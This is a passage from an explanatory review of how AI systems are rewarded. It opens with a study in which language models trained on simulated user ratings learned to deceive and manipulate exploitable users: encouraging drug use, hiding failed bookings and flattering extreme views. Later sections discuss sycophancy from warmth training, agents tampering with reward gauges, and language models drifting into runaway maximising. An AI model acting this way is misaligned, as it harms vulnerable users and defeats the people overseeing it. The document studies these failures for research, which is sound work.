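In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training language models on user approval could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second language model simulated the users and rated the replies. The team then used the Kahneman–Tversky Optimization algorithm to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process several times. The table describes the four settings.

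| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to question whether the user should travel |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
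| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The team found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy-like setting, because many real people would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore made only some of the users exploitable, giving them profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were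 gullible.

Even a small group of exploitable users matters if the model can identify them. Suppose 2% of users give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, and the others do the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. If the model must treat all users alike, it does better by giving good advice, which protects the exploitable users. But a model that can tell the groups apart can average 1 by misleading the exploitable users with encouragement and giving everyone else good advice.

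Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful wishes.

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The team tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to recognise as deception.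 In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little after training, and they did not change at all when 2 percent of users were exploitable. An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that appears only with a few users. When asked to reason before answering, a trained model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not reliably have revealed the problem either.

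The main weakness of these experiments is that they involved no real users. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and, in the setting with risky actions, assumed that users who tried them would enjoy them. The experiments show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that the exact number matters little if 2 percent of users is enough for the model to learn this. GPT-4o-mini was also both the filter and the judge of most results, so the study could have missed harms that GPT-4o-mini doesn't recognise.

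Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more cautiously that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

### Training on a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) used simulated users to make a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, more empathetic, whereas Williams and colleagues used them to expose a problem. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user, who had a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make this person feel and updated a mood score from 0 to 100. The reward for a conversation of up to ten turns was the final score divided by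 100, as in the exam example.

The table compares the original model with the best trained version, which wrote down its thoughts before each reply. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday conversation | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

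The share of emotional-support conversations that failed, ending with a mood score below 10, fell from 76 to 9 percent after training. The model's other abilities changed little. But none of these tests measured whether the model would now agree with a user's false belief or support a bad decision.

DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so some of the large gain in emotional support may come from learning what pleases that particular model. Wang and colleagues report that the mood score agrees well with established psychological questionnaires. This is useful evidence for the score in general, but a score can stop tracking empathy once a model has been trained to raise it.

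Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulated user reaches each score through explicit reasoning steps. They hoped this would prevent reward hacking. Someone can check whether the reasoning makes sense, but can't compare the score with a real person's mood because the user is simulated.

Their main test for hacking was whether the model raised its score by writing longer replies. It did not do so consistently, and they concluded that it had learned real empathy. But length is only one possible shortcut. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with a small language model as judge learned to repeat earlier messages, reaffirm details and ask needless questions. When the researchers added a reward to control length, other shortcuts appeared.

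In the empathetic model's replies, praise and what the team called deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as progress from shallow solutions to real support, and note that the best model's advice, when it gave any, had begun to improve the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself, although a language model has no life of its own to tell about. A model could do either more often without understanding the user any better. The paper reports no clear case of reward hacking, but its tests couldn't rule out flattery.

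Wang's team found that models did worse after training with a user who was harder to please. This user accepted 33 percent of the model's approaches instead of 52 percent and revealed less about its feelings. The model that trained with it scored 66.4 on the original emotional-support test, compared with 79.2 for the one that trained with the easier user. Without written reasoning, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. The models that trained with the easier user also did better when the harder user gave the test. The researchers suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. A strict user also doesn't necessarily reward what is good for the person, since a user can be hard to please and still want to hear only praise.

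Some later systems use more detailed emotional rewards. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a score for empathy with a score for sounding human. Neither score directly checks whether the advice is right, and if the two are simply added, training can favour whichever is easier to raise. *EIBench* (2026) rewards the result of the whole conversation and also individual turns that leave a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, so the model can learn which replies helped. Unless the model loses as much reward for upsetting the user as it gains for comforting them, it could collect reward by repeatedly doing both, like the robot that drains and recharges its battery. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) considers whether models trained for empathy acquire a hidden goal of seeking validation.

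### Warmer answers and more mistakes

*RLVER* did not test for the risk that a model becomes more pleasant but less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did so in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

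The experiment shows that two objectives, warmth and accuracy, can conflict in a language model even when nobody asks it to give up one for the other. It doesn't show reward hacking or any other failure of reinforcement learning, because it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples and has no reward to maximise.

After the training, the share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

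The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points more when the user also expressed an emotion. The extra errors were most frequent with users who were sad or mistaken, and these users may most need a correct answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also examines the link between emotional messages and agreement.

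Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. To see whether any retraining would have done the same damage, they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Errors after cold training rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This is strong evidence that the style mattered, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

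On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So the stable mathematics and programming scores in *RLVER* are weak evidence that its model remained truthful with upset users. To check this, someone would have to ask the model factual questions in emotional conversations, including some in which the user is wrong.

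It is uncertain how large the effect is in practice. The questions had clear answers, and real users may not often combine a factual question, a personal disclosure and a false belief in one message. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the conflict between warmth and accuracy comes partly from human conversation, where people soften or avoid hard truths to stay on good terms, and partly from raters who prefer warmth to correctness. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. It is still unclear whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

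## Alternatives to a weighted sum for agents with several needs

A developer who rewards a chatbot for both warmth and accuracy has to decide how to combine the two rewards. In a weighted sum, enough warmth makes up for any loss of accuracy. An agent with several needs of its own has the same problem.

Suppose a robot needs battery charge and coolant, has run out of both, and can collect ten units a day in total. It could collect ten units of charge and no coolant, written (10, 0), or five of each, written (5, 5). The robot overheats without coolant, so its designer prefers (5, 5). The table shows how the two plans rate under five rules.

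| Rule | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of $\ln(1+x)$ | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| Fall in distance from set points of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with large gaps counting for more | 41 | 106 |
| At least 4 units of each | fails | passes |

The plans tie under the plain sum, and any extra weight on charge makes (10, 0) better. Three of the other rules favour balance, but each has its own weaknesses.

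### Rewards measured from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics of homeostatic rewards as a theory of animal behaviour. The reward is again the fall in drive, but two exponents, $n$ and $m$, now shape the drive:

$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

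As before, $h_i$ is the level of need $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point.

A satisfied need yields no further reward because its distance is already zero. Overshooting also counts as distance, so a robot has no reason to hoard. With both exponents at 1, a robot that is 3 units short of charge gets a reward of 3 for taking 3 units, 1 for taking 5, and −2 for taking 8.

This doesn't guarantee balance, because with both exponents at 1 and both needs below their set points, the reward is a plain sum again. That is why the third row of the table shows a tie. Keramati and Gutkin assume that $n > m > 1$, and the fourth row uses $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. An urgent need then also reduces the reward for meeting another. Reducing a charge deficit from 10 units to 5 gives a reward of 75 if the coolant is at its set point, but only 38 if the coolant is also 10 units short. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to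 the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

Their main result is that maximising this reward is the same as staying close to the set points. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\big).$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the agent earns most by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as low as possible. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a drive of 6, recharging fully at once earns 6, while waiting ten steps first earns 3.6. Without discounting the second term disappears, and a robot that stays empty until the last day earns as much as one that recharges on the first. (A potential-based version would deduct $\gamma D_{t+1}$ instead of $D_{t+1}$, and the whole reward would then cancel, leaving no reason to recharge at all.)

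A homeostatic agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a warning signal and then ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the ethanol lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

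### Wrong set points and false readings

This reward depends on correct set points. If the right level is 5 for both needs, (10, 0) earns nothing and (5, 5) earns 35, again with exponents of 4 and 2. If the designer mistakenly sets the level for charge at 20, (10, 0) earns 298 and (5, 5) earns 176, so the robot fills its battery and overheats.

A small bonus can have the same effect as a wrong set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each helping of very tasty food. With a squared drive and helpings of size $K$, the agent behaves as though its set point were $T/(2K)$ higher. If each charge adds 2 units and the designer adds a bonus of 8 for plugging in, the robot aims 2 units too high, just as it would if its gauge read 2 units too low. In simulations, agents with access to the tasty food settled above their set point and ate more in total.

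The equivalence between reward and stability also depends on accurate estimates of what the agent takes in. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, although water quenches thirst by either route. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate the benefit of what they consume, which would also explain the appeal of saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener.

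A robot that calculates its reward from a battery gauge has a similar weakness. If the reading is 6 units below its set point, tampering with the gauge to raise it by 6 earns as much reward as charging the battery by 6. Once the reading reaches the set point, the robot gains nothing from more tampering, which is better than endlessly seeking higher readings. But it gains nothing from recharging either, so its battery runs flat.

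Designers must also decide whether a surplus is actually harmful. A symmetric drive rewards a robot 2 units over its set point for running its motors to waste the surplus. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes this kind of drive from one that reduces only shortages, since an animal that has eaten enough would not try to make itself hungry. Penalising only shortages stops the waste but gives the robot no reason to leave supplies for others.

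Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents avoid dangerous extremes without experiencing them. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point, and none moved more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps. But each action changed the level by only one unit, so an agent could always turn back. A robot that can empty its battery on one long trip doesn't have that protection. Their theory also covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, and they leave social rewards and novelty for future work.

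### Minimum levels and strict priorities

A designer can instead set a minimum that the agent must reach before anything else counts. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, the agent first compares its options by safety, ignoring any safety above a threshold, and then breaks ties by performance. With a threshold of 4 units of coolant, our robot prefers 5 units of charge and 4 of coolant to 100 of charge and 3.9 of coolant.

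Under this rule, no amount of charge can make up for a coolant shortage, so the rule removes the trade-off between needs that causes trouble in a weighted sum. It can also select compromises that no choice of weights would produce. If the mining company described earlier requires at least 4 tonnes of zinc and then maximises copper, it chooses the mixed mine at (4, 4).

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) used this ordering for low-impact agents, which try to complete a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. In one simulated world, an agent carries bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can hold two at once, but then it may drop one, and in one version dropped bottles break. In a world based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its path. It can quickly push the box into a corner, where the box will be stuck, or take more steps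 and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.

An agent that uses a threshold depends heavily on where it is set. Slightly below the threshold, the agent gives up any amount of performance for a little more safety, while above it, extra safety only breaks ties. If every useful action seems likely to miss the threshold, the agent may do nothing useful. Small errors in its estimates can also put an option on the wrong side, as with the submarine policy that wrongly appeared to meet its time limit.

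Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, compares safety objectives to constraints in an optimisation problem, which limit the solutions but are not maximised. Pihlakas thinks most safety objectives should be soft constraints. An agent could accept a small violation in exchange for better performance, but the penalty would grow exponentially with the size of the violation.

### A curve that punishes losses more than it rewards gains

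Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested a smooth alternative to the threshold. Their best-performing function is called split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent applies $f$ to the value of each objective and adds the results. A value of 3 becomes 1.4, and a value of −3 becomes −19. Offsetting a −3 on one objective would take a value of nearly 200 million on another. Gains elsewhere can still offset small losses, since a −1 needs only about 4.6 on another objective.

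In the world with breakable bottles, the agent had one reward for quick deliveries and another for keeping bottles off the floor. The team judged it by a separate score, which took off 50 points for each bottle left behind. Over 5,000 episodes, SFELLA agents learned faster than agents with a threshold and made fewer mistakes while learning. In some runs, the threshold agents stopped improving at deliveries around episode 2,000 and did not catch up until about episode 4,000, probably because they were still making random exploratory moves, which made any attempt to finish the task seem too risky under the threshold. By the end of training, both methods performed equally well.

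Replacing the smooth curve with increasingly coarse steps eliminated SFELLA's advantage. This supports the explanation that a smooth curve helps by always giving the agent some reason to improve on both objectives.

SFELLA did worse than the threshold in Sokoban with the original rewards, and it did poorly with the breakable bottles when the safety reward was multiplied by 100. Across 16 tests with rescaled safety rewards, it was better than the threshold in five and worse in two. These results don't show that either method is better in general. SFELLA's success with the bottles is more impressive because the threshold was already well tuned to the original tasks, but it is little evidence of how the methods would compare on tasks where nobody has tuned either one.

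SFELLA is also very sensitive to units. If the designer measures a need in units a tenth as large, −3 becomes −30, and its transformed value falls from −19 to about −10 trillion. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* lists this calibration as an unsolved problem, along with choosing the zero point that separates gains from losses. Because the agent applies the curve to average values, it can also make the averaging error described earlier, in which alternating between two extremes looks like a compromise.

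A curve can fail when it doesn't match the form of the reward, as another of the team's functions did. It squared the safety value and made the result negative, which assumed that safety values are never positive. But the rewards in these worlds measured changes, so undoing damage gave a positive value, which the function turned into a penalty. Agents with this function did worse than agents with a plain sum.

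### Curiosity against self-preservation

A closely related function, $-e^{-x}$, treats losses in the same way but has an upper limit, so large gains hardly count. Matthias Rolf introduced it to reinforcement learning in 2020 as MORE. Smith's team compared it with SFELLA in a world where agents had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold. As gold became more valuable, the MORE agents eventually visited it less often. At the highest value, they spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 258 for the SFELLA agents. The SFELLA agents ended up with slightly less food and drink. A designer would prefer SFELLA if the agent should respond to unusual opportunities, but might prefer MORE if only basic needs matter.

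Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, used a version of MORE to keep curiosity from endangering an agent. If $V_k$ is the value of objective $k$, the agent maximises

$$-\sum_k e^{-(V_k - c_k)},$$

where a higher $c_k$ gives an objective higher priority. They set this constant at 5 for energy and physical health and at 0 for curiosity. When energy and curiosity have equal values, a small gain in energy counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as the same gain in curiosity. The two count equally only when energy is 5 points ahead. After that, more energy matters less than more curiosity, so the agent goes exploring.

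The researchers compared this agent with one that used a linear sum, in a small and a large grid world with rewards and hazards. They either kept energy and health as two separate objectives or added them into one. The table gives the share of time each need's running total was clearly negative, over ten runs of 100,000 steps.

| World | Need | Linear sum | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Combined | 44% | 1% |
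| Small | Energy | 97% | 2% |
| Small | Health | 7% | 1% |
| Large | Combined | 91% | 2% |
| Large | Energy | 97% | 10% |
| Large | Health | 58% | 2% |

The exponential agent achieved this without exploring less. It found the valuable squares at least as reliably as the linear agent, which often failed to find the most distant one in the large world.

The novelty bonus explains part of the linear agent's trouble. The bonus for a square depends on the share of time the agent spends there, so a square it visits 1 percent of the time keeps the same bonus forever. Under the exponential rule, once the value for curiosity is high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the agent can have little incentive to explore more even though the bonus never fades.

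The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Al-Husaini and Rolf report no search for a better weight on curiosity in the linear sum. Their description of the bonus also contains an error. The bonus would always lie between 7.5 and 7.9 with the formula and constants they print, yet they report periods when the total for curiosity was negative. This makes it hard to tell how strongly curiosity competed with the other needs, or whether a smaller weight would have fixed the problem.

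### A separate learner for each need

Another option is to divide the agent into several learners, each trained on the reward for one need. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared such a modular agent with a single learner that used one combined measure of success, on a task that required keeping several simulated bodily quantities near their set points. The modular agent explored without an added exploration bonus, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes this kind of design, in which each part learns its own policy, as divide and conquer.

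The robot probably explores because different needs become urgent at different times. When the robot is short of coolant, the coolant learner has more influence and leads it away from the charger to places it would otherwise have no reason to visit.

An agent with separate learners still needs a rule for choosing one action. If it adds the learners' values, (10, 0) and (5, 5) tie as before, unless each learner's reward already has diminishing returns.

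Adding the values can also count the same opportunity twice. Suppose one path leads to a station with 6 units of charge and 6 of coolant. Another leads to a fork with 9 units of charge on one side and 9 of coolant on the other, and the robot can take only one. If each learner calculates its value as if it will control the choice at the fork, both rate the second path at 9, for a total of 18 against 12 for the first path. The robot goes to the fork and gets 9 units of one resource and none of the other. Each learner can avoid this mistake by learning from what the robot does at the fork, but its estimates then change whenever the balance between the needs changes.

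Keeping the values separate also lets an agent change its priorities without relearning. A reader of Smith and colleagues' essay thinks that brains partly work this way, with hunger raising the value of a plan that involves eating and nausea lowering it.

### Benchmarks for agents that need enough but not too much

Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such needs. In the simplest, food is always good. In others, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food, or must balance food and drink, sometimes while collecting gold and silver. The agent can observe its own internal levels. The table gives average scores for an agent that acts at random, two standard learning algorithms (DQN and PPO), the language model GPT-4o-mini, and hand-written rules.

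| World | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.9 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food within limits | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, with gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −182.9 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −182.6 | −167.6 | 16.8 |

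DQN and GPT-4o-mini did as well as the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but no better than chance when too much food was harmful. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. Training and testing DQN on a single fixed map helped only a little, raising its score with limited food to −72.9.

An agent that scores close to the random agent may have eaten without stopping, or it may have learned almost nothing from a reward that was negative nearly all the time. Since the score can't distinguish between these failures, the result is better evidence that standard algorithms have difficulty learning such needs than that they turn into maximisers. The evidence on GPT-4o-mini is even weaker, because Pihlakas could afford only one trial per world. This small model also learned only from the messages in its conversation, without further training.

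*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long, simple text tasks, such as keeping one or two quantities near a target or balancing two quantities that have no upper limit. The models often acted sensibly for many steps, then began to ignore the target or to maximise one quantity and neglect the other. The failures started at different points but usually looked similar after that.

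Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether the old worry about runaway maximisers, which came from reinforcement learning, also applies to language models. Their results suggest that it can, although models have improved a great deal since 2025 and newer ones may balance their objectives for longer. These failures did not come from training on a badly combined reward for the task, so a better formula might not prevent them. A short test can also miss them completely.

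### Choices for a designer

The designer of an affect-modulated goal system has to decide how far an emotion may move the weights. The right limit depends on the weights at which behaviour switches. The delivery robot described earlier crosses the bridge if the weight on a bump is below 4 and takes the road if it is above 4. If fear can raise the weight only to 3, it never changes the route, but a limit of 6 allows it to. The designer should work out these switching points first and then decide which of them an emotion may cross.

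A limited signal can also get stuck near its limit. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, stress can raise the agent's learning rate to at most six times its normal value. After a sudden change in the task, stress rose and the agent recovered, but stress then settled at about 4, which kept the learning rate almost exactly at that maximum even though the agent no longer needed it.

The speed at which emotions change should fit the length of the agent's tasks. With the settings in EILS, half the effect of a single shock on stress fades in about 14 steps, while for curiosity it takes about 69. On a 40-step errand, such stress could rise and fall again before the agent arrived, and any goal that depended on it could change twice on the way. Slower changes avoid this but leave the agent afraid for longer than necessary. The paper also warns that an agent whose learning responds too strongly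 to stress may mistake ordinary randomness for a change in its world. (Where mood also scales rewards, the update speeds help determine whether it keeps oscillating.)

Switching goals too readily wastes time even if the emotions are accurate. Suppose our robot always serves its most urgent need, and the charger and the coolant tank are six steps apart. If it leaves the charger as soon as coolant becomes slightly more urgent, it may walk six steps for every unit it collects. A simple remedy is for the robot to start charging when its battery falls to 3 and continue until it reaches 9. The MORE agents in the world with gold had a milder form of this problem, spending 1,855 of the last 5,000 steps on the empty squares between resources, compared with 1,620 for the SFELLA agents. This was apparently because the MORE agents tried to stay balanced at every moment.

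Designers also have to let the agent read internal variables such as its charge level without letting it edit the gauge, the set point or the rule that combines its needs. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent whose values conflict may gain by removing one of them, so this restriction matters more when the agent has several needs. A robot that could switch off its need for coolant, for example, could collect charge all day. One safeguard is to check the gauge against something the robot doesn't control, such as the amount of electricity the charger has supplied.

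Finally, the designer should test the agent across the whole range of weights that its emotions can produce. Holding fear fixed at several levels in turn and recording what the agent does shows where its behaviour changes abruptly, which the average reward can hide. Keeping several candidate agents until the end also helps. *MOAE* (2026), a method for improving language-model agents, scores task performance, the quality of the steps taken and safety separately. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all three scores, so the people deploying the agent can choose a trade-off after seeing the results. With the same computing budget, simpler methods were still competitive for some models and objectives.

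These tests need many repetitions. Pihlakas saw cases where DQN agents did well in 95 percent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 percent. At that failure rate, ten trials would all succeed about 60 percent of the time, and a designer would need 59 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.
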